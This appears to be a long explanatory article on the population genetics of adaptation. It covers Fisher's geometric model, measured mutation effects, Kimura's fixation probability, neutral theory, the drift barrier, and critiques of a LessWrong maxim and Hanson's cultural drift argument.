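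For peaks of other shapes, the average harm from a random change depends on the distance from the peak. The harm grows with distance if the objective falls with the fourth power of distance, but is greatest near the peak if the objective falls in proportion to distance. Tenaillon reports that measurements of how pairs of mutations interact support a roughly quadratic peak for whole organisms, though single genes may differ.

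### Likely small gains and rare large ones

Fisher concluded that adaptation must proceed by very small mutations, since these are the most likely to help. According to Tenaillon, this convinced many biologists that no experiment could detect the individual mutations behind an adaptation. In the 1980s and 1990s, however, geneticists who mapped the genes behind trait differences found some with large effects. Lenski's bacteria also acquired single mutations that raised fitness by up to 10%.

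Kimura gave part of the explanation in 1983. Most new mutations, even beneficial ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. A beneficial mutation survives this stage with a probability roughly proportional to its benefit, for reasons given in the next section. Very small improvements, though common, therefore rarely last.

The next table quantifies the trade-off, again for n = 100 and d = 1. Its fourth column counts harmful mutations as zero because selection removes them. The last column uses a formula for the speed of adaptation given below.

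| Length r | Chance of improvement | Average gain, if an improvement | Average gain per mutation | Speed of adaptation (fastest = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 46% | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 6% |
| 0.12 | 27% | 0.0074 | 0.0020 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.011 | 0.0017 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.00002 | 2% |

A mutation's chance of survival is roughly proportional to its benefit, so the fourth column is also proportional to the chance that a mutation of that length both helps and becomes established. This chance peaks at a length of about 0.12, which is Kimura's correction that intermediate mutations contribute most often. Mutations that become established are also larger than the typical beneficial mutation. When improvements are rare, Tenaillon gives their average benefit as about twice that of beneficial mutations in general.

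The speed of adaptation depends on benefit once more, because an established mutation raises fitness by the size of its benefit. If s is the benefit of a mutation and p(s) describes how often each value occurs, then the logarithm of fitness rises per generation by

N × μ × ∫ 2s² p(s) ds,

where N is the population size, μ is the mutation rate per individual, and the integral covers positive values of s only. One factor of s comes from survival and the other from the size of the improvement. This shifts the best length up to about 0.19, at which 18% of mutations help.

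Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, used this formula to ask how the number of traits affects the speed of adaptation. Suppose n rises from 25 to 100 while d stays at 1 and r at 0.2. The chance of improvement halves, from 31% to 16%. The benefits also become smaller, because less of a random mutation's length now lies along the line to the optimum. A mutation with a smaller benefit is less likely to survive and contributes less if it does. Together, these three effects slow adaptation about elevenfold. Orr showed that the speed falls at least as fast as 1/n, and he called this the cost of complexity.

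How much complexity hinders adaptation depends on how mutations are assumed to affect complex organisms. Orr's version keeps a mutation's total length r fixed, so each trait changes less when there are more traits. Hwang and colleagues think the data better support another version, in which each trait changes by the same amount however many there are, so r grows with √n. Going from 25 to 100 traits would then double r from 0.2 to 0.4 and cut the chance of improvement to 2.3%, compared with 16% if r stayed at 0.2.

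Far from the optimum, large mutations make the fastest progress, but close to it only small ones help. *The population genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 2002) summarises the pattern this produces as a population adapts to a new environment. The mutations that become established have roughly exponentially distributed sizes, with a few large and many small, and their average size shrinks by a nearly constant proportion from one step to the next. This happens even if large mutations keep arising at the same rate, because fewer of them help as the population nears the optimum.

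An algorithm can use its success rate to adjust its own step length. In the early 1970s the engineer Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of evolution strategies, worked out the best step length for an algorithm that tries one random change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. On a round peak with many dimensions, progress is fastest when about 27% of trials succeed. This is the same optimum as Kimura's, a length of 0.12 in the table, because both maximise the average gain per trial. In a narrow corridor that rises at a steady slope, the best rate is about 18%. As a compromise, Rechenberg proposed the one-fifth success rule, which lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of recent trials succeeded and shortens them if fewer did.

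You can apply the rule without knowing the distance to the peak. With n = 100 and the step length always at its best value for the current distance, each trial reduces the remaining distance by about 0.2% on average, so the distance halves about every 340 trials. If the length instead stays at 0.12, fewer than one trial in a hundred succeeds by the time the distance has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. A very high success rate is also a bad sign. At r = 0.02, nearly half of all trials succeed, but the average gain per trial is only about a third of the best available.

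### Measured effects of mutations

In early experiments, researchers relaxed natural selection, let mutations accumulate, and measured the resulting decline in fitness. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, this work on fruit flies, bacteria and yeast showed that most new mutations are harmful and that their effects vary widely. Researchers can now build and measure thousands of mutants directly.

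Harmful effects range from imperceptible to fatal. *Horizontal gene transfer dynamics and distribution of fitness effects* collects several estimates. In f1, a virus that infects bacteria, 20% of single-letter DNA changes were lethal, and the mean loss of fitness was around 11%. In *E. coli*, harmful spontaneous mutations lowered fitness by less than 1% on average, and random insertions of DNA by less than 3%. The virus has a very small genome, so we would expect a random change to hit something essential more often.

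Estimates of how many mutations have no effect differ widely. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that only 6% of single-letter mutations in yeast leave the growth rate unchanged. Earlier work by Lynch and colleagues had estimated that between 0.1% and 1.8% of all yeast mutations have discernible effects on fitness, which would leave more than 98% with none. Some of this gap may arise because the earlier estimate counted only discernible effects. A statistical model can infer many tiny effects that no measurement of a single mutant would detect.

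Beneficial mutations are rarer still in most studies. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed large sets of engineered mutants. A reviewer summarised the result by saying that about 1% of protein-changing mutations are beneficial. That is more than biologists had expected, though neutral and harmful mutations still vastly outnumber them. The data came from yeast and *E. coli*, and Jianzhi Zhang, one of the researchers, cautioned that multicellular organisms may differ, according to SciTechDaily.

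In field studies of thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often use, beneficial mutations have been much more frequent than the older literature predicted. *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* reports this result for mutations induced with a chemical, in line with earlier work on nine founder lines in 22 combinations of founder and field. A previous experiment with the same chemical had found uniformly harmful effects on performance, but it used a higher dose and did not pass the mutations through several generations. In the newer study, the extra generations may have given the worst mutations time to disappear. The plants may also have been some distance from the optimum for their fields, which in Fisher's model would raise the share of beneficial mutations.

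### How well Fisher's model predicts

The model predicts that poorly adapted organisms should have more ways to improve than well-adapted ones. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, tested this with viruses that infect bacteria. They kept some populations so small that chance overwhelmed selection and fitness fell. As fitness fell, the rate of beneficial mutations rose drastically, and the decline eventually levelled off. Tenaillon reports that as many as 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit viruses, while the experimenters detected none in very fit ones.

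*Rates of fitness decline and rebound suggest pervasive epistasis* found a similar dependence on starting fitness, both while mutations accumulated and while populations recovered afterwards. Simulations of the experiment also showed that, even when the researchers repeatedly cut each population down to very few individuals, selection during the growth in between still favoured beneficial mutations and removed the most harmful ones. Such accumulation experiments can therefore make new mutations look less harmful than they are.

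The prediction also holds for one part of a cell. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* followed bacteria from six founder strains that differed in how badly their protein-building machinery worked. Populations from three of the founders acquired 5, 10 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, while those from the other three acquired none. The number of these mutations fell as the founder's initial fitness rose, with a correlation of −0.993, though this is based on only six founders.

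*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of inserting DNA into every gene of Lenski's *E. coli*, using bacteria from across 50,000 generations of evolution. The share of harmful insertions changed little, while beneficial ones became much rarer, especially those with large benefits. This is close to what a quadratic peak predicts, but the test is imperfect because an insertion usually disables a gene altogether, and Tenaillon notes that Fisher's model represents such changes poorly. *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules* found the same pattern in computer simulations, where mutations had almost constant effects at every stage of adaptation and only the ratio of beneficial to harmful ones changed.

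Other predictions fit less well. For an organism at the optimum with many traits, the model implies that mutations should all be about equally harmful, as in the last row of the first table, but measured effects range from none to lethal. Tenaillon concludes that either the number of traits that matter is small, or most mutations do not affect every trait. In large-scale studies of gene function, most of the mutations examined affected only a few traits, which favours the second explanation.

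A good statistical fit is only weak evidence for the geometry in Fisher's model. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* fitted a distribution derived from the model to genome data, but describes it as functionally equivalent to two standard curves that involve no geometry. Hwang and colleagues also cite a comparison of several data sets that raised doubts about how widely models of this type apply. Orr (2002) thought the model could train intuition and yield rough predictions, but could not be taken literally. The experiments largely support that judgement. The model correctly predicts how the chance of a beneficial mutation changes with fitness, but it predicts the size of harmful effects much less reliably.

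### Flat directions and moving peaks

The number of traits in Fisher's formula may be smaller than the number a biologist could list, because many directions of change may hardly affect fitness. Suppose that only ten of 100 traits affect fitness, but a mutation of length 0.2 still spreads over all 100. Then tr(Q) is 10 instead of 100, and the average harm falls from 0.02 to 0.002. With d = 1, the chance of improvement rises from 16% to 46%.

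When traits differ in importance by degrees, Tenaillon gives an effective number of dimensions,

n_e = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ combines how strongly mutation and selection act in direction i. If ten directions have λ = 1 and ninety have λ = 0.01, the effective number is about 12. A round peak with 12 traits would then have mutation effects with a similar mean and spread.

Estimates of the effective number of dimensions for real organisms are low, but they disagree. The spread of mutation effects gives 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Studies of beneficial mutations give about 3 for one soil bacterium and 26 for *E. coli*, while a study of decline and recovery gives 9 for *E. coli*. A method based on the fitness at which populations settle gives 10 and 40 for two viruses. Viruses are not more complex than worms, so these methods must be measuring different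 things. Tenaillon suggests that the lowest figures reflect how many traits a typical mutation affects rather than how many exist. He also describes an experiment in which small artificial neural networks evolved to fit simple or complicated curves. Their effective number of dimensions depended more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the network.

In some models, changes in many directions have no effect at all on fitness. Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, suppose that an organism's fitness depends only on its least fit trait, much as the shortest stave limits how much water a barrel holds. If each mutation affects one of 100 equally mutable traits, only 1% of mutations affect the least fit trait, and only these can raise fitness. The rest have no effect on fitness unless they make another trait worse than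 the current weakest. Fitness alone would then be a poor measure of how much damage mutations have done.

Curvature can itself evolve. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a population of networks that copied themselves with a high rate of mutation. Many mutations were lethal at first, but over time lethal mutations became less common, and neutral or slightly harmful ones more common. When mutations are frequent, a lineage on a broad, flat peak can do better than one on a higher but narrower peak, because fewer of its offspring are badly damaged. If the lineage on the flatter peak takes over, selection has reduced tr(Q) in the formula for average change.

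Mutations are also more likely in some directions than in others. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* compared bacterial strains that tend to make different kinds of copying error, and measured what fractions of their mutations were beneficial and harmful in two growth media. The effects of random change therefore depend on which changes a system tends to produce, as well as on the shape of the peak.

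The optimum can also move. A population that was at the old optimum is then some distance from the new one, and changes that used to do harm may help. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum*, found that when the optimum moves gradually, the mutations a population accumulates depend largely on how fast the environment changes relative to how fast the population can adapt.

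A helpful mutation can also become harmful when the environment changes. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, examine a discrepancy between laboratory and natural evolution. In constant laboratory conditions, DNA changes that alter proteins usually accumulate faster than those that do not, a sign that many of them are beneficial. Comparisons of natural genomes nearly always show them accumulating more slowly. Mutations that help in one environment and hurt in the next could explain the difference, since few would last long enough to spread to the whole species. In the later model by Song and colleagues, such a mutation is harmful on average over many generations in different environments.

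Changes in the population itself can even move the peak. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* rebuilt five mutations that had spread early in Lenski's experiment and that biologists had thought were always beneficial. Their advantage often depended on how common they already were. Whether a change is an improvement can thus depend on the rest of the population, even in a flask with a constant temperature and food supply.

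### Do changes to an optimised thing make it worse?

*Changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, generalises the geometric argument into the maxim that any unplanned effects of changing an optimised thing will make it worse. Its example is a traveller who buys a watch on an alien planet. The watch seems to run slow, so he replaces a gear. He then removes a spring that seems to cause an oscillation, and sands an uneven disk into a perfect circle. A repairer later explains that the new gear follows the wrong kind of year and expands differently in the heat, that the spring had compensated for such expansion, and that the uneven disk had allowed for the planet's elliptical orbit.

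The post supports the maxim with a picture of a hill. As long as the hill curves downwards, a step away from the top loses more height than the opposite step gains. This is correct, and it explains the average harm, because pairing every perturbation with its opposite cancels the slope and leaves only the loss from curvature. The post adds that many dimensions turn a possible large loss or small win into a "definitely medium loss". This is also correct at the very top of a round peak. If each trait changes by a normally distributed amount, the standard deviation of the loss there is 141% of its average with one trait, but only 14% with 100.

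"Definitely" is too strong below the top. In Fisher's model with 100 traits, mutations of length 0.02 at distance 1 from the optimum do harm on average but still help 46% of the time. The maxim also fails in flat directions, where unplanned effects do nothing, and in places where the surface curves upwards. For example, every small step from the bottom of a valley leads up. It would be more accurate to say that unplanned effects do harm on average wherever the objective curves downwards, and almost every time if they are large compared with the room left for improvement.

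A system that has been optimised may still be far from an optimum, because selection may have had little time or the environment may have changed since. The success rate of small random changes gives some indication of how far. If nearly half of them help, the steps are short compared with the distance still to go, or few directions matter. A low success rate is harder to interpret, because every single change can do harm while almost all of a genome is still random, as in Peck and Waxman's extreme model. A later section covers random changes to large language models, which are an important test because some of the changes still help after long training.

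This argument applies only to unplanned effects. A deliberate change has a direction, and its planned benefit can outweigh the harm from its side effects. With the numbers used above, side effects equivalent to a random step of length 0.2 do 0.02 of harm on average, so a repair with a planned benefit of 0.03 is still worth making. The harm grows with the square of the side effects' size, so halving their size cuts the harm to a quarter. This is a good argument for making small, isolated changes to things that already work well.

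The maxim also holds only for the objective that was optimised. The watchmakers had designed for their own planet's year, so a traveller who wanted the other kind of year would have been pleased with the new gear. The post suggests that the principle applies to human biology and systems of government, and invites readers to dispute which cases count. Each case depends on what the earlier process selected for. Natural selection favoured bodies that left descendants, so by that measure a contraceptive does severe damage, even though it does what its user wants.

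## When selection outweighs chance in a population

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. Some harmful mutations still spread through a whole population eventually, and most helpful ones disappear, because luck plays a large part in which individuals leave offspring. For example, a deer with slightly better eyesight can still drown before it breeds. Genetic drift is the resulting change in how common each gene variant is, and its strength depends mainly on population size.

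*The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) compares genetic drift to drawing coins from a pile of 50 heads and 50 tails. Drawing 100 times, with each coin put back, gives 50 heads on average but rarely exactly 50. The heads and tails drawn then make up the pile for the next round. As *Structural Drift* explains, the average change is zero at every step, but the share of heads wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%. It then stays there unless mutation brings the lost variant back. A variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

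The selection coefficient, s, measures how strongly selection favours a variant. If s = 0.01, each copy of the variant leaves 1% more copies on average than the alternative does, and if s = −0.01, it leaves 1% fewer. Humans and most other animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies of each gene.

Suppose half of those copies are of the favoured kind. Selection with s = 0.01 then raises their share by about 0.25 percentage points per generation. Chance typically moves it by 1.1 points in a population of 1,000, and by 11 points in a population of ten. But selection always pushes the same way, so its total effect grows in proportion to time, while random changes partly cancel, so theirs grows only with the square root of time. With 1,000 individuals, the effect of selection matches that of chance after about 20 generations. With ten individuals this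 would take about 2,000 generations, but chance eliminates one of the two variants after about 28 on average.

### Kimura's fixation probability

Kimura turned this contest into a formula. He treated a variant's share of the population as a continuous quantity that spreads out like a diffusing particle, a method that *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* describes. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives the result in a general form. The probability that a variant reaches fixation is

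(1 − e^(−2cN_e s p)) / (1 − e^(−2cN_e s)),

where p is its starting frequency, c is the number of gene copies per individual, and N_e is the effective population size, explained below. A new mutation in an animal with two copies of each gene starts at p = 1/2N. If N_e equals N, the formula becomes

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

As s approaches zero, this approaches 1/2N. That makes sense, because one of the 2N copies will eventually be the ancestor of all the others, and without selection each has the same chance.

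| Population N | Helpful mutation (s = +0.01) | Neutral mutation | Harmful mutation (s = −0.01) | Helpful chance divided by harmful chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.0% | 5% | 4.1% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 3.1% | 2% | 1.2% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.05% | 1 in 10^19 | 2 × 10^17 |

In a population of 1,000, the helpful mutation reaches fixation about 40 times as often as a neutral one, and the harmful one almost never does. In a population of ten, their chances of fixation differ only slightly. The ratio in the last column is e^((4N − 2)s), or roughly e^(4Ns). Selection therefore starts to outweigh chance when 4N|s| is about 1, which for a 1% effect means a population of 25.

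The helpful mutation still fails 98% of the time with 1,000 individuals, and a larger population would not improve its chances. Its fate depends mostly on the first few generations, when only a handful of copies exist and all of them can disappear by bad luck. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies with an average of 1 + s, and let π be the chance that the descendants of one copy never die out. The line dies out only if every one of those copies founds a line that dies out, so

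1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

For small s, the solution is π ≈ 2s, so a beneficial mutation's chance of survival is roughly proportional to its benefit. With 50 copies in the population, a mutation with s = 0.01 survives 63% of the time, and with 150 copies 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that s stays constant and that nothing else happens to the mutant's descendants. *From Bad to Good* examines simulated populations in which these assumptions do not hold. Harmful mutations spread in them because a later mutation in the same lineage can make the earlier one helpful. The language paper considers mutations that help only when other people have them too, as a gene for communication might. These mutations have a lower chance of fixation and take longer to reach it, because the first carrier gains nothing.

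### Effective population size

Chance usually plays a larger role than the number of individuals in a population suggests. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of genetic drift, where numbers stay constant and every individual has an equal chance of reproducing. *From Bad to Good* approximates it by the average number of individuals that produce offspring in each generation. This is an upper limit, because some parents may have many more offspring than others.

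A population's effective size can be much smaller than its actual size. A herd of ten bulls and 990 cows has an effective size of about 40, because half of all genes in the next generation come from the ten bulls. Temporary crashes also lower effective size. A population that numbers 1,000 for nine generations and ten for one has an effective size of about 92 over the whole period.

Harvey shows how chance can outweigh selection even among 1,000 simulated organisms. Hinton and Nowlan designed the simulation in 1987 to study learning. Each organism had 20 genes, and each gene was right, wrong or undecided. An organism could try random settings for its undecided genes up to 1,000 times during its life, and the sooner it found the right combination, the fitter it was. Selection quickly removed the wrong genes. Richard Belew, who later analysed the simulation, expected the undecided genes to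 disappear too, but more slowly.

In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, however, every organism was still undecided at one or more of the 20 genes after 500 generations. Learning a single setting takes so few tries that inheriting the right one raises fitness by only 0.19%. These organisms carry one copy of each gene, so the quantity to compare with 1 is 2N|s|, which is 3.8. By Kimura's formula, a variant with that advantage still dies out 13% of the time when it starts at half the population, and this could happen at any of the 20 genes in each run. The first successful organism also made undecided genes more likely to persist, because its descendants typically supplied at least half of the gene pool within ten generations and spread any undecided genes it carried along with the good ones.

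### Neutral and nearly neutral change

In 1968 Kimura proposed that most of the genetic differences that build up between species are neutral. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* sets out the positions in the debate that followed. All sides accept that most new mutations are harmful and that selection removes them. They disagree about substitutions, the mutations that reach fixation. Selectionists hold that most substitutions were beneficial, while neutralists hold that most made no difference to fitness.

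The neutral theory makes a surprisingly simple prediction. If μ is the rate of neutral mutations per gene copy, then 2Nμ of them arise in each generation and each has a 1/2N chance of fixation. The rate of neutral substitution is therefore

2Nμ × 1/2N = μ.

Population size doesn't affect the rate at which neutral mutations become fixed, because a larger population produces more of them but each is less likely to spread. If μ stays constant, neutral differences build up at a steady rate, which biologists use to estimate when two species split. But each fixation is slow. According to *Mating system and speciation I*, a neutral mutation that spreads to everyone takes about 4N_e generations to do so, where N_e is the effective population size. Geneticists put the long-term N_e of humans at around 10,000, which makes the time about a million years.

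Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in 1973 to mutations with very small effects. A mutation is nearly neutral if 4N|s| is below about 1, so the same mutation can be nearly neutral in a small population and clearly harmful in a large one. With an effective size of 10,000, the boundary is at about |s| = 0.000025, an effect too small to measure in any experiment on animals.

The dispute has outlasted the original claims of both its founders. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of several versions of the neutral theory at once. Evidence from genomes is also easy to misread, because common statistical methods can mistake a change in the strength of selection against harmful mutations for a sign of beneficial ones. Chen (2021) surveyed primates, birds, fruit flies and thale cress, found that this strength rarely stays constant for long, and concluded that much of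 the published evidence for adaptation between species needs reassessment.

Even if most substitutions are neutral, complex adaptations still need selection. Suppose a position in the genome has a better and a worse variant, with s = 0.01 and mutation equally likely in either direction. Over a long period, chance alone would give the better variant 50% of the time. Based on the ratios in the table, selection raises this to 59% with ten individuals and 98% with 100. If an organ requires the better variant at 20 such positions, all 20 would have it about one time in a million without selection, one time in 34,000 with ten individuals, and 69% of the time with 100. This calculation treats the positions as independent, which real ones often are not. But it shows how a slight bias at each position can make a combination common that chance alone would almost never produce, while substitutions elsewhere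 in the genome remain random.

### The drift barrier

Genetic drift also limits how good an adaptation can become. As a trait nears perfection, each improvement usually brings a smaller benefit. Once the benefit of the next improvement falls below about 1/(4N), selection can no longer reliably favour it over the mutations that undo it. Michael Lynch and colleagues call this limit the drift barrier.

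Their main example is how accurately cells copy DNA. More accurate copying helps mostly because descendants acquire fewer harmful mutations. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* calculates the chance that a variant with normal copying will take over a population that makes many copying errors. The chance is about 2s(k̄ − k), where s is now the harm done by each mutation, k̄ is the average number of harmful mutations per individual, and k is the number carried by the individual in which the variant arises. For example, if each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1% and the average is five, a variant that arises in an individual with three has a 4% chance of taking over, but one that arises in an individual with five or more has almost no chance, however accurate its copying is.

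In an asexual organism with one copy of each gene, a variant that cuts copying errors by a tenth has a long-run advantage of about a tenth of the rate at which harmful mutations arise. The advantage is 0.5% if one newborn in 20 has a new harmful mutation, but 0.0005% if only one in 20,000 does. In a population of 10,000, the smaller advantage is a tenth of the level at which selection begins to matter, so copying accuracy should stop improving well before harmful mutations become that rare.

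In *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012), Sung and colleagues reported that species with larger effective populations have lower mutation rates. This supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to, because geneticists often estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. Overestimating the mutation rate therefore automatically leads them to underestimate the population size. Accurate copying may also take time and energy, which would limit how far selection improves it. A large population also does not guarantee a low rate. By 50,000 generations, six of Lenski's populations had much higher mutation rates, up from four earlier, because variants that cause errors can spread together with the beneficial mutations they produce.

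### Evolution with and without selection

Lenski's *E. coli* populations are among the clearest cases of selection outweighing chance. Each fell to about five million cells at the daily transfer and grew back to about 500 million. At five million cells, 2N|s| is 1 for a mutation that changes fitness by one part in ten million, so genetic drift could decide the fate only of mutations with the tiniest effects. The researchers froze samples every 500 generations so that they could later revive any population's ancestors. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, ever more slowly but with no sign of an upper limit.

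Chance still affected which mutations arose and when. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. Later samples evolved the ability more readily than earlier ones, which suggests that previous mutations had made it easier to evolve. Selection favoured citrate use once it appeared, but the population first had to acquire an unusual set of mutations.

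Mutation-accumulation experiments are designed to let chance outweigh selection. The researcher restarts each population from one or a few randomly chosen individuals, generation after generation, so that a mutation's effect has little influence on whether it survives. Only mutations that kill or sterilise their carriers cannot be passed on.

Katju and colleagues (2015) varied the strength of selection in one such experiment. In *Fitness decline in spontaneous mutation accumulation lines of Caenorhabditis elegans with varying effective population sizes*, they kept 35 lines of a tiny roundworm for 409 generations, starting each generation with one, ten or 100 worms. In the single-worm lines, the number of offspring fell by 44% and survival by 12%. The lines with ten or 100 worms showed no significant decline.

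| | Lenski's *E. coli* | Roundworms, one parent | Roundworms, ten or 100 parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest population | 5 million cells | 1 | 10 or 100 |
| Generations | 50,000 | 409 | 409 |
| Result | Fitness still rising | 44% fewer offspring | No significant decline |

Ten worms were enough for selection to outweigh chance because the harmful mutations had large effects. Katju and colleagues estimated that a harmful mutation in the single-worm lines reduced the number of offspring by about 16% on average. For an effect that large, 4N|s| is about 0.6 with one worm and about 6 with ten. These figures are only a rough guide, since Kimura's formula was not meant for such tiny populations or for worms that fertilise themselves. The larger lines may have accumulated many mutations too mild to detect in the laboratory.

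Fitness can also fall more slowly than this. Kibota and Lynch (1996) regrew *E. coli* populations from a single cell each day and estimated that harmful mutations arise at a rate of at least 0.0002 per cell per generation, or one every 5,000 generations. Bacteria have small genomes and copy them accurately, so a lineage can go many generations without selection before its fitness falls much.

The decline is a random walk away from a peak, and it happens because there are more ways to move away from the best point than towards it. In Fisher's model, a random mutation of length r lowers the logarithm of fitness by r²/2 on average at any distance from the optimum, so k mutations that selection has not filtered lower it by kr²/2 on average.

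### Adaptation that looks neutral

Laboratory measurements and genome comparisons seem to conflict on how much selection matters. Jianzhi Zhang's group tried to explain why in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*. They found that 1% of protein-changing mutations were beneficial. The effective population size of yeast is about ten million, so a mutation with a benefit of only 0.1% reaches fixation about 40,000 times as often as a neutral one. If 1% of protein-changing mutations were that good, proteins would change hundreds of times faster than neutral DNA. The group's own estimates of the ratio between these two rates exceeded 10,000, and implied that about 99% of protein-changing substitutions are beneficial. But the group had noted in earlier work that in natural genomes, proteins nearly always change more slowly than neutral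 DNA.

Their explanation is that environments change before most beneficial mutations can spread. A mutation with s = 0.01 multiplies only about sevenfold in 200 generations, far too little to grow from one copy to a whole population. If it is harmful in the next environment, selection removes it. Mutations that help in one environment and hurt in another show antagonistic pleiotropy. Environmental changes don't affect neutral mutations, so these make up most of the substitutions, and the genome looks as if it had evolved mostly by chance even though the population is constantly adapting.

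Song and colleagues compared the model, in which mutations are harmful on average over many generations, with versions in which the same mutations are neutral or beneficial on average. Only mutations that were harmful on average produced both the slow change in proteins and the low share of adaptive substitutions that biologists observe. In some simulations, such as those where each environment lasted very long, the result looked adaptive instead.

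They tested the model on yeast over about 800 generations. In each of ten experiments, they moved twelve populations between ten growth media and compared them with populations kept in just one of the ten. They counted a mutation as beneficial if at least two of the twelve populations had mutations in the same gene, a rule that produced about 10% false positives in simulations. As predicted, beneficial mutations made up a smaller share of the genetic changes in the populations that were moved. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten experiments taken separately, but the combined result was clearer.

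The journal published the reviewers' criticisms alongside the paper. One reviewer pointed out that the genes tested were not essential for survival, so the study left out many lethal mutations. The researchers replied that fewer than 20% of yeast and *E. coli* genes are essential, and that their conclusion held even when they counted only statistically significant benefits and divided that number by ten. Another reviewer called the paper's account of the neutral theory a straw man. A third noted that nobody knows what the effects of mutations look like in nature. Tenaillon, who signed his review, doubted that the model might matter even more for animals and plants than for microbes, because a long-lived organism passes through many conditions in one lifetime and its fitness is already an average over them.

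The yeast experiment does not settle the dispute over the neutral theory. One reviewer noted that adaptation could be slower in changing environments even if the theory were correct, and the researchers agreed that they had designed the experiment to test their own model. Their case against the neutral theory depends instead on their measurements of mutations. Chen's warning about genome statistics does not apply to those measurements, but they come from a few genes in artificial conditions.

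It is also unclear how common the required trade-offs are. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) tested 80 single mutations from *E. coli* mutation-accumulation lines on different carbon sources. Only 11% helped on one source and hurt on another, and the share among beneficial mutations was about 4%. Results differ for mutations that have already outcompeted others. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tested three single mutations that had raised the fitness of yeast in a constant environment, and all three lowered it under starvation.

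*Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In a large population, many beneficial mutations compete at once. According to McEnany and Good's theory, mutations with larger trade-offs can spread even if they do worse on average across environments, because a lineage that is briefly ahead produces more new mutations. Trade-offs could thus be common among successful mutations even if they are rare among new ones. If so, Song and colleagues' model needs fewer such mutations than their critics might suppose. Song and colleagues still have to explain how populations cope when a change of environment suddenly makes many common variants harmful, which they leave to future work.

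### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human cultures are declining in a similar way to the unselected worms. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, sets out his reasoning. Selection between species produces more adaptation than selection within them, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. In the last few centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few, and war and famine now destroy fewer of them. Most cultural change therefore happens inside cultures, with little selection to correct it. Hanson sees falling birth rates as one result.

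Hanson also made the case in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay for the online magazine Quillette, and discussed it in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that he has come to see his own culture as broken since learning about cultural drift. In his post *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds a source of copying errors. Modern societies teach abstract values more than specific rituals, and people have to infer those values from what others do. Each person infers something slightly different, so the values change from one generation to the next. Hanson was still developing the argument in September 2026, in posts such as *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*.

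The name is misleading, because large societies do not undergo anything like genetic drift. When millions of people copy a habit, sampling error is tiny. Small, isolated groups can lose a skill by chance if the few people who have it die without teaching it. Birth rates have also fallen in many countries at the same time, which suggests shared causes such as contraception, schooling and city life. Hanson uses "drift" more loosely, for any change that selection does not keep in check, even if it has a steady direction. His argument also concerns competition between whole cultures, of which there may be only a handful. Selection among so few would be weak and slow, but we cannot use Kimura's formula to calculate how weak, because cultures borrow from one another and merge.

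A more serious difficulty is that people choose many cultural changes deliberately, whereas the roundworms declined because their mutations arose without regard to their effects. A culture need not die for its people to abandon customs they think do harm, copy neighbours who seem to do well, or use science to solve problems that would once have destroyed a society. Hanson's best reply is that some changes are much easier to test than others. A farmer can try a new plough on one field and compare the harvests. A norm about marriage works only if a whole community shares it, and its effect on the number of grandchildren takes decades to appear. So the argument depends on how well people judge the long-run effects of norms. Hanson has not shown that their judgements are no better than chance, and they need only be somewhat better, because a small bias in one direction adds up over time.

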